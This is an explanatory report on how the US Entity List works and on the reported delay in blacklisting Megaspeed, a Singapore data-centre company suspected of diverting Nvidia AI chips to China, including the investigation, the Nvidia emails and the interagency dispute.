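# The US Commerce Department's delay in adding Megaspeed to the Entity List

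## The Entity List and how a company is added to it

In November 2026, unnamed sources said the US Commerce Department had been delaying new additions to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for two months. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of passing restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese users, stayed off the list during that time, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four other agencies wanted it added. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the list.

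Megaspeed has said it conducted "lawful business", The Straits Times reported in *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Whether Commerce was slow, and whether any delay did harm, depends a good deal on what a listing is and who can make one. The rules are public and fairly short, and some of the press coverage got them slightly wrong.

### Why the United States restricts AI chips

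Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. The US government limits which of these chips may go to China. One of the reasons officials have given is military. In *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that writes and enforces export controls, listed Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and several related companies for acquiring American goods in support of China's military modernisation and for directly supplying the Chinese military and security services. BIS also said that two of the companies were involved in producing high-performance chips for AI and other "dual-use" applications, meaning ones with both civilian and military value.

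Bessent's reason was commercial. According to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026), he told CNBC that President Trump did not want China to receive any Nvidia chip above the H100, an older data centre model, and that any leakage gives China an advantage and hurts American companies in the AI race. The commercial and military aims are different. If a Chinese internet company trains a shopping assistant on smuggled chips, that does little for the People's Liberation Army, but it is the leakage Bessent was complaining about. The same processor can serve both purposes, so the controls have to depend on who ends up with the chip as well as on what it can do.

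Export controls are hard to enforce when a third country is involved. A data centre in Malaysia can buy Nvidia servers and then ship them to China. Export lawyers call this diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a user, place or purpose that its export did not authorise. The data centre can also keep the servers and rent them over the internet to a Chinese customer, which raises separate legal questions because the chips stay in Malaysia. American officials have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, so they need the host government's permission to carry out an end-use check, a visit to see whether the goods are where the exporter declared them to be.

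Much of the suspicion falls on South-East Asia. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary had shipped Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this sort of conduct in its "lawful business" statement. Commerce listed seven companies in November 2026, all under Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The region's trade in rented AI computing also seems to be large, though the evidence is thin. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes billion-dollar prepayments for such rentals in connection with the November listing.

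### What the government has to show

The Entity List is a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began publishing it in February 1997, according to FreightWaves' *BIS adds 12 to Entity List*, and later widened the grounds for listing a party (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). By September 2025 the list covered more than 3,400 entities, according to Kharon, a firm that analyses sanctions and trade risk. An entry can name a company, a research institute, a government body or a person, or it can give only an address, for instance where several listed companies share one.

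The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the legal test for adding a company like Megaspeed to the Entity List in *§ 744.11 License requirements*. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is involved in them now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. BIS may not use this section to list a US person, such as Nvidia.

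Under that test, a company can be listed for posing a risk, without a finding that it diverted any chips. BIS even counts risks that come from circumstances outside the company's control, such as a host government that keeps blocking an end-use check. Because the test requires specific and articulable facts, a hunch is not enough. An official must be able to state the facts, but doesn't have to prove them to a judge beforehand.

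BIS also gives five examples of conduct that qualifies, beginning with support for terrorists. The fifth and broadest covers conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR, where the officials deciding the case believe that reviewing the party's transactions in advance would help BIS prevent violations. A data centre operator that could not account for its servers would fit this example fairly easily, and the five examples are only illustrations. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that when Commerce did list Megaspeed, it relied on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not assert that diversion had occurred.

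### From a proposal to a published rule

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs the committee, the State, Defense and Energy Departments have seats, and the Treasury joins "where appropriate". The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the committee's procedure in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, which it last amended in September 2024. CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement had the same wording in August 2026.

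Any agency on the committee may propose a name. It sends the proposal to the chair, a Commerce employee, who circulates it to the other members. They must vote no later than 30 days after the chair first circulates the proposal, unless all of them agree to postpone. It is worth noticing where that clock starts. BIS set no deadline for the circulating itself, so a chair who sat on a proposal could hold up the vote without missing any deadline in the supplement. (This is a point about the text. Bessent did not accuse Commerce of doing it.)

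Adding a company to the list requires a majority vote of the committee, while removing one or changing an existing entry requires a unanimous vote. Any one department can therefore block a removal indefinitely, but no department, including Commerce, can block an addition with its vote alone.

*Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports an interview in which Bessent named Treasury, "War" (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), State and USTR as the agencies in favour of listing Megaspeed. Defense and State have seats on the committee, but USTR, the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements, does not. If Treasury also had a vote in this case, it, Defense and State made a majority of five, whatever Commerce and Energy thought. If it did not, Defense and State had two votes out of four and needed Energy, which Bessent did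 not mention. Bessent said only that the agencies were "in favor" and did not describe a formal vote.

A department that disagrees with the result of a vote can escalate the matter, first to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries sit, then to the cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. A proposal also moves to the next stage if it fails to get a majority decision by the deadline, so a two-two split over Megaspeed would have sent the proposal up a level rather than ended it.

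The chair then passes the committee's final decision to BIS, which drafts the amendment to the list for publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under Supplement No. 5, a final decision counts as clearance to publish from every member agency, including any that voted against it, so the amendment goes through no further interagency review. BIS does not have to invite public comment either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these rules from the usual notice period.

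But BIS set itself no deadline for publishing an addition once the committee has voted for it. An entry has no effect until it is published, so the company can go on buying as before. Only an agency that is "not satisfied with the outcome of the vote" can appeal, so an agency that won the vote and is still waiting for the rule has no formal step to take, though its secretary can complain to the White House.

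This gap can be long. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing.

When Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen", he meant that Commerce employees circulate the proposals and draft the rule, though other departments can propose additions and outvote Commerce. Rogelberg wrote that the decision on Megaspeed "ultimately lay with" Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Lutnick could hold up publication, but this overstates his power over the decision itself, because on paper his department has one vote.

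Commerce also has a quicker option. BIS can write to an individual exporter under § 744.11 to say that sales to a particular customer now need a licence. The factual test is the same as for a listing. An official can give the notice orally if a letter follows within two working days. The committee may choose this route instead of a public entry. However, the letter binds only the exporter who receives it, so a reseller who has not been notified can keep selling.

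### What a listing does

Once a listing takes effect, anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring within a country the items it covers needs a licence from BIS if the listed company is a party to the deal, whether as buyer, intermediary, consignee or end user. The seller is responsible for complying, even outside the United States, so a Malaysian reseller of American servers must comply just as Nvidia must. Bot Mutiny reported that the requirement for Megaspeed and the other six companies extends to all items subject to the EAR, which include a great deal of ordinary American equipment and software as well as advanced chips.

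Sellers can still apply for a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges the application under the review policy that the committee attached to the entry. The usual policy, and the one in Megaspeed's entry, is a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it. Licence exceptions let many routine exports go ahead without an application, but § 744.16 of the EAR rules out almost all of them for listed parties.

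Legally, adding a company to the Entity List is a precaution about future transactions, not a conviction, and no court takes part. Prosecutors must pursue criminal penalties for breaking the export rules separately and prove their case. In practice, a listing can shut a company out of the American supply chain, and officials have sometimes talked about it as a punishment. Alan Estevez, then the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said of those who violate the controls, "They will pay a price", in the bureau's *Commerce Adds 26 Entities to the Entity List* (2024).

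A listing also does not let anyone seize goods. Neither § 744.11 nor § 744.16 allows anyone to take back chips that a company already has, so servers running in a data centre on the day of the listing can keep running there. The listing can, however, restrict the supply of replacement parts that are subject to the EAR. A listing does not freeze assets either; the Treasury's sanctions office freezes bank accounts and other property, using its own lists under other laws.

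In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an Affiliates Rule to extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones. That November it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, the date given in its note to § 744.16. During the suspension, a listing covered only the parties named in it. The listing of 23 November 2026 has separate entries for Megaspeed companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

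Getting off the list is difficult. A listed company may ask for removal in writing, and the committee then votes under the same timetable. A single objection defeats the request unless an agency takes the matter to a higher level and wins there. The company has no appeal within the export control system. In October 2024, BIS removed Sandvine, a technology company with entries under six countries, after what BIS called "significant reforms" to stop customers from misusing its products against democracy and human rights. The same rule removed a Chinese company, Hefei Bitland, because it no longer existed.

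### An ordinary listing: September 2025

On 12 September 2025, BIS added 32 entries to the list. These were the first additions since March, and they came while Washington and Beijing were holding high-level trade talks, according to Kharon. BIS placed 23 of the entries under China, three under Turkey, two under the United Arab Emirates and one each under India, Iran, Singapore and Taiwan. The entries cover 29 separately named companies, because BIS listed one Fudan company under three destinations and a shipping facilitator, Smart Mail Services, under two.

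The rule took effect on 12 September, four days before it was scheduled to be published in the Federal Register. Even a prompt listing can let through goods that the seller has already shipped. BIS allowed shipments that were aboard a carrier that day, under an actual order, to continue to their destination without the new licence if they arrived by 14 October.

BIS gave a reason for listing each company or group, usually in a sentence or two, but published little of the evidence. Some of the reasons concern past acts. BIS listed two Chinese semiconductor firms, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, for acquiring American chipmaking equipment without the necessary licence. The equipment was for two companies already on the list, both part of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS listed an Indian trader, AR Sales, for diverting or trying to divert goods to Russia and for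 evasive behaviour that frustrated end-use checks.

BIS added other companies because of risk alone. It listed four Chinese companies named NetForward because they "pose a risk of circumvention of export controls" and of diversion to listed parties, but it did not allege that they had diverted anything. It added three biotechnology companies because of an unacceptable risk that they would use or divert American goods for a military medical academy. These are the closest parallels in the September rule to what Commerce later did with Megaspeed, and they are some evidence that Commerce never had to find that Megaspeed had smuggled anything before listing it.

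The consequences of listing also varied. Most of the 32 entries carry a presumption of denial. The three Turkish companies, which BIS accused of diverting electronics to Russia, got the harsher "policy of denial". BIS kept case-by-case review of certain satellite data for one Chinese research institute. Shanghai Fudan and its affiliate Sino IC also received a footnote designation, which extends the licence requirement to some goods made outside the United States with American technology. The case of Smart Mail Services shows how the
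Commerce blacklist differs from the Treasury's. The Treasury sanctioned Hossein Hatefi Ardakani, the man behind the smuggling network, in December 2023. Commerce listed Smart Mail Services, which BIS described as a facilitator of his network, 21 months later, and the listing only imposed a licence requirement.

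## Megaspeed and the investigation into its Nvidia chips

Megaspeed was a much bigger target than a shipping facilitator like Smart Mail Services. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le, founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved the new company within four days, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The US government has been investigating it since 2024. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the authorities had filed no charges as of 7 December 2026.

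### From games to data centres

Megaspeed was originally 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese games company 7Road Holdings. The subsidiary was inactive, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). 7Road sold it to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company that Alice Huang controlled. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, dates the spin-off to about five months after the Biden administration first restricted AI chips.

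The timing looks suspicious, but it is weak evidence because many people started AI computing companies in 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for Nvidia chips.

By December 2025, US investigators were asking whether Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips into China without licences, and whether the company, though registered in Singapore, was really Chinese. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that either finding would mean a breach of the US controls. Chinese ownership could therefore put Megaspeed in breach even if all its servers had stayed in Malaysia.

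The public evidence on ownership is suggestive at best. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes 7Road as having ties to the Chinese state. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a network of companies. Past investment is weak evidence of who controls a company now. The sale to Huang Le Ltd. doesn't establish who controls Megaspeed either, since British Virgin Islands companies don't have to publish their shareholders' names.

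Megaspeed is a neocloud, the trade's name for a common type of company that rents out computing time over the internet. It offers Nvidia H100 servers and GB200 racks, along with storage and virtual machines, for work such as machine learning and visual effects. The GB200 belongs to Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips more powerful than the H100 and H200, as do the GB300 systems that Megaspeed later ordered.

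A Straits Times reporter who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in October 2025 saw no signs of activity. The company had one director, and a family member at his home address said that he did not live there and seemed to be based in China. The empty office proves little, because Megaspeed's machines are in other countries, but most companies with billions of dollars of equipment on order have staff in their offices.

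### How a small company ordered billions of dollars of equipment

Press reports in November 2026 said Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to about $3 billion in 2024. They also said its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data are broadly consistent with these reports. Thairath Online reported that Megaspeed had imported around 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, and that more than half were Blackwell chips.

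The most detailed figures come from documents that Reuters obtained. They cover 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totalling about $13.3 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Megaspeed records uncover US$13bil in Nvidia deals involving Chinese firms* (2026). The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it is not a measure of turnover. Reuters could not establish which of the deals went through.

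Speedmatrix placed some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist. Reuters listed these:

| Equipment | Quantity | Price |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 Blackwell computing modules (July 2025) | 249 | $804 million |
| Further components for those modules | not given | $136 million |
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578 million |
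| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547 million |
| H100 servers, another order | 1,088 | $265 million |
| H200 servers, another order | 818 | about $199 million |

These orders alone total about $2.5 billion. A company with $33 million in assets could not have paid for them itself, which raises the question of where the money came from.

Some of the money for Megaspeed's hardware seems to have come from its customers, particularly Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese internet group Alibaba and appears repeatedly in the documents. Commerce added Apex to the Entity List alongside Megaspeed in November 2026. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, in connection with an agreement running to March 2028. Both work out at about $3.45 million per machine. Speedmatrix's GB300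 modules cost about $3.8 million each, including further components. If the machines were comparable, Apex's deposits would have covered most of their price.

Apex had a $445 million agreement involving 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of H200 servers Speedmatrix ordered. This match also suggests that Megaspeed bought the servers with Apex in mind, though it does not prove it.

Megaspeed also needed data centre space. The documents include a seven-year, $897 million agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. Under a proposed deal, Computility Technology would deliver a further 100 megawatts in two phases during 2026. There were also smaller Malaysian leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science. Outside Malaysia, the Thai subsidiary was fitting out 85 racks of GB200 servers for a site in Bangkok, and Apex had an arrangement worth about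 $340 million for 625 systems in Indonesia. DayOne Data Centers cut ties with Speedmatrix after the US listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

### Chips in China and chips used from China

Reports about Megaspeed often conflate two suspicions. One is that somebody physically sent restricted chips to China, which is illegal without a US licence. The other is that Chinese companies remotely used Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia or Indonesia, which was largely legal. Thairath Online noted that US rules still permitted companies to rent AI chips to Chinese customers for use outside China. Nvidia defended such rentals as a way to keep American technology in the lead, while some security officials and politicians called them a loophole.

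Reports differ on where the $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips went. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* says in its headline that Alice Huang helped move 240,000 banned chips "into China". A summary of a broadcast by the Korean channel YTN, which accompanies EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), gives the same sum but says the chips reached "Chinese companies". These claims are very different, because chips in a server that Alibaba rents in Johor have reached a Chinese company without entering China.

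The best evidence of Nvidia chips in China comes from loan filings that Bloomberg reviewed. They concern the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), in The Business Times, carried Bloomberg's finding that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered Nvidia hardware at the site as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The documents, which went to Chinese regulators in November 2026, gave a serial number for a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle.

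A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Shipping either product to China without a US licence has never been legal.

This is fairly strong evidence that Blackwell hardware got into China, but much weaker evidence that Megaspeed sent it. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg traced the GB300 rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, but the big Speedmatrix orders in the Reuters documents went to Aivres. Shuoyao described its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", which acknowledges some ties. Connecting the rack to Megaspeed would require knowing who bought it from Gigabyte and how it travelled to Shanghai, and neither fact is public.

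Bloomberg had found a different kind of evidence a year earlier, reporting in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported far more Nvidia hardware than seemed to be running in its known data centres. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but some of the missing chips could have been in data centres that the reporters had not identified, or in storage until a new building was ready. The Computility site, for instance, was not due until 2026. End-use checks are meant to establish where the chips are in cases like this.

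In November 2026, the Malaysian government was still looking into the possible shipments to China that The Information had reported. Its trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any of the chips it had imported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

The evidence for remote access is better, and most of it comes from Megaspeed's own paperwork. Late in 2024 the company was approving monthly computing-service agreements with Apex worth around $14 million to $16 million each. A later $1.1 billion supplement added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, a measure of calculations per second, to be delivered by the end of February 2026. Companies rent out computing power on terms like these. The data centre leases also point to remote access, because Megaspeed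 would have had little use for nearly 200 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia if it had meant to send all its chips to China.

The Apex contracts might account for most of Megaspeed's Blackwell imports. If each of the 1,055 machines in the March 2025 entries was a full rack of 72 chips, as seems likely from the price, Apex had reserved about 76,000 Blackwell chips. Judging from customs data, Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000 by November 2025. This rough arithmetic relies on incomplete records and cannot show where any particular chip went, but it suggests that a large part of Megaspeed's business was legal.

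Both suspicions could be true, since Megaspeed could have rented most of its servers to Alibaba and still let a few hundred disappear. Reuters could not establish who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether Megaspeed and its partners obtained whatever US licences they needed. The contracts with Apex were also unusual for rentals if the customer was paying most of the price of the machines in advance. A smuggling charge depends on where the servers are, though their location may not matter to an official who worries about China's total computing power.

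Megaspeed denies diverting chips. In a statement dated 23 December 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected and reviewed its operations over six months and confirmed that there was "no evidence of any violations". China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company still stood by this statement in November 2026. Nvidia has said the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

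The inspectors have so far not confirmed these denials, which makes them less convincing. BIS has published no findings that clear Megaspeed, and the Malaysian ministry was checking the company's chips again eleven months later. Nvidia's position is also a little awkward because it stopped selling to Megaspeed in the same year that it says the claims were debunked.

### The official timeline

On 17 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments issued an unusual public account of an open investigation, the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). They said they wanted to give the facts and correct "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting".

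Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring for semiconductor diversion. In May 2025 its investigators requested Nvidia's records of any sales to Megaspeed, whether Nvidia had made them itself or through other companies. The next month, June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list of customers it refuses to supply. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive. After this enforcement action, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments promised to bring "the full extent of the law" against Megaspeed for any crimes it may have committed.

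Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told lawmakers that US authorities asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, EconoTimes reported. He did not say which authority. If he is right, Nvidia had some notice of official interest in Megaspeed about half a year before it stopped selling to the company. In February 2025, also before the sales stopped, Singaporean police opened an inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases.

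黃 (2026) noted in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that the joint statement announced no charges and gave no number of chips or sum of money. The statement also omits the result of the end-use check. The departments mention only a check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officers, while the customs data on its imports come from Malaysia and Indonesia. Inspectors visiting Singapore could conduct an interview and obtain some documents, but they could not count servers in Johor from there.

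It is also unclear how much Nvidia's no-sell decision achieved. A no-sell listing is company policy and binds only Nvidia. Speedmatrix placed its $804 million order for GB300 modules with Aivres, not Nvidia, and the order is dated July 2025, a month after the decision. Aivres may never have delivered the modules, it may already have had them in stock, or the restriction may not have covered Megaspeed's affiliates, a question that EconoTimes says later came under scrutiny. The order shows at least that Speedmatrix still expected to be able to buy Nvidia's best hardware.

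### The emails from Nvidia's lawyer

On 9 November, eight days before the joint statement, The New York Times published a much less flattering account of the investigation. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes it at length. The newspaper reported that Commerce investigators had been working on Megaspeed for months when their work suddenly stopped in late 2025 and the case went to the Justice Department.

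The trouble began when Teter emailed the investigators to ask for information about the inquiry and said that Jeffrey Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Kessler runs BIS as under secretary, which made him the investigators' boss, and he reports directly to Lutnick. Companies do talk to investigators about cases that involve them, but the agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked Kessler's name. Some of them thought that his dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case.

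Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a collection of press reports and official responses, gives a timeline based almost entirely on unnamed officials. The emails arrived in August 2025. The investigators declined a meeting with Nvidia and forwarded the emails to their superiors. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

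Some of the coverage oversimplified the story. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the order of events accurately, but its headline could easily lead readers to conclude that Nvidia asked for the inquiry to end and Kessler ended it. The New York Times's sources, however, said that officials moved the case to the Justice Department quickly to protect it from any suggestion of undue influence. Some of them thought Kessler had inadvertently exposed himself to such accusations. None of the published extracts describes Kessler ordering the halt.

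A further allegation comes from a small outlet, YAC News, whose *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reported that after Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, someone told investigators to clear their contacts with Nvidia through him, and that Commerce has not said who gave the instruction. The allegation needs better sourcing, but if true it would matter a great deal, because the instruction would have put the official Nvidia had approached between the investigators and the company.

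Commerce denies the allegation of interference. A spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book". According to 黃, Commerce officials also said the senior official had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the inquiry.

The two accounts agree that Commerce opened the case in 2024 because it suspected diversion, that its investigators did substantial work in 2025, and that the Justice Department then took over and is treating the matter as a possible crime. The joint statement does not mention the emails or the pause, and the departments did not identify which reports they considered inaccurate.

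The two accounts differ on why the case moved. In the official version, a successful inspection led to a criminal investigation, which is ordinary because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. In the newspaper's version, the case was moved to save it. The dates are consistent with both. The inspection was in June 2025 and the halt came late in the year, so if the handover was simply the next step after the inspection, it took several months, as large investigations often do. Both explanations could also be true, because prosecutors may have already wanted the case and wanted it more urgently once they learned about the emails.

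In October 2025, a couple of months after Teter's emails, Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to look into the allegations against Megaspeed. Commerce had opened its inquiry the year before and, if The New York Times's timing is right, had just stopped it or was about to.

Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were also looking at the emails, and examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials had influenced the inquiry. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a broader accusation from insiders, that Lutnick and his deputies had impeded several investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling. According to the report, one source said that cases "died inside Commerce", and investigators turned to the FBI.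 The Justice Department still has the Megaspeed case, but if the accusation is right, it makes the innocent explanation of the 2025 halt somewhat harder to accept.

### Alice Huang

Megaspeed became front-page news in autumn 2026 mainly because of the personal life of its former chief executive, Alice Huang. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. Investigators had put her under surveillance as part of the smuggling case and so discovered her close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not a relative. China Money Network reported that he later acknowledged to Nvidia that the two had been intimate, and that Nvidia opened an investigation.

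Jensen Huang resigned after admitting to several extramarital affairs, including this one. Nvidia's board brought him back as chief executive less than two weeks later, a few hours before Commerce announced the listing of Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

The spying allegations remain unproven, and China's embassy called them groundless smears. The Justice Department has not determined whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, 黃 reported, and Singapore has said that its own inquiry into her was unrelated to espionage. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or its own secrets. The Justice Department did not open a formal investigation into Jensen Huang. Attorney General Todd Blanche concluded from the continuing inquiries into Megaspeed and another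 Nvidia customer, Super Micro Computer, that there was no evidence Jensen Huang had broken the law, according to a Reuters report quoted in Political Wire's *How Trump Determined Jensen Huang Is Not a Threat* (2026).

None of this is evidence about where the servers went. If the relationship helped Megaspeed get chips, that would be a serious matter for Nvidia and its customer vetting, but the chips could still all be in Malaysia. And if Alice Huang was a spy, she may have been more interested in Nvidia's plans than in its hardware. The scandal explains why, in November 2026, the President, several committees of Congress and most of the world's business press were suddenly paying attention to a two-year-old export control case.

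Megaspeed has tried to distance itself from its founder, Alice Huang. On 15 November 2026 it said that she had left on 30 August 2025 and had no role in the company. It gave Newsweek the same statement, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). The company declined to comment on her private life. It had hired outside lawyers to investigate the press reports about its business, and it called the reports' assertions "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

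That internal inquiry covers, among other questions, whether Megaspeed complied with the export controls on its chips, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). In December 2025, the company said three sets of inspectors had already answered that question.

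## The reported delay, May to November 2026

While prosecutors investigated what Megaspeed had done with its chips, officials in other departments wanted Commerce to stop the company from getting more. They said Commerce delayed acting for about a year. Most of this account comes from anonymous sources. Scott Bessent became the first cabinet member to publicly confirm part of it when he spoke on CNBC on 13 November 2026.

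Most of the detail comes from two Axios stories published on 11 November by the same two reporters. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, described a confrontation between Bessent and Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, published a few hours later, reported that the argument continued in the Oval Office. The Oval Office story relies on six "high-level" sources, some of whom heard the discussions firsthand and others who were only briefed on them. The sources Axios quotes are all critical of Lutnick.

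The story then spread quickly, which made it look better confirmed than it was. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) and McHardy's *Trump Goons' Tense Situation Room Clash Is Leaked* (2026) both credited Axios. The New York Times had its own sources for part of the story, though some of them may also have been Axios's sources.

### Warnings from autumn 2025

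In autumn 2025, White House and intelligence officials began pressing Lutnick and his senior advisers to act against Megaspeed, according to Curi and Caputo's unnamed sources. Commerce paused its own investigation later that year, but the pause did not rule out a listing. The sources did not say whether officials were asking for a listing in 2025 or for some other action.

The same sources said that Lutnick had spent the past year "undoing" other officials' efforts to hold Megaspeed to account. That is a more serious charge than slowness, because it implies that he reversed what others had already done. The Situation Room story gives no example. The closest is in the Oval Office story, where an official described Lutnick meeting Trump privately to change the president's mind about limiting exports.

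Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, also received repeated warnings about Megaspeed at meetings of the cabinet members' deputies. He replied that it was "a decision for the secretary", meaning Lutnick. *Trump Officials Clashed Over Firm at Heart of Nvidia Affair* (Swanson and Mickle, 2026), in The New York Times, reported much the same answer and said that the deputies had specifically been discussing a blacklisting. Neither newsroom dated the meetings.

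Both newsrooms reported Kessler's answer, so it is probably genuine. It is slightly strange, though, because Commerce has only one vote on listings. Kessler may have meant only that Lutnick would decide Commerce's own position, which would be ordinary. Or the officials may have been treating Lutnick's consent as necessary, regardless of the rules.

### The memo of May 2026

In May 2026 Lutnick received an intelligence memo before a trip to China, again according to unnamed sources. Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, oversaw the memo. The two Axios stories describe its contents differently. In the Situation Room story, a source says Lutnick was personally handed a memo outlining "the problems with Megaspeed". In the Oval Office story, the memo is highly classified, went to Trump and other officials, and concerns Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice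 Huang.

These are most likely the same document, which may well have covered both subjects. But its contents matter for judging what Lutnick did next. Details of Megaspeed's handling of its chips could have included the "specific and articulable facts" that a listing requires, whereas a report of a chief executive's affair with a suspected spy would have been alarming but contained little information about where the servers were. By Megaspeed's account, Alice Huang had also left the company nine months earlier. Without the text, it is hard to say how strong a case Lutnick had for listing Megaspeed.

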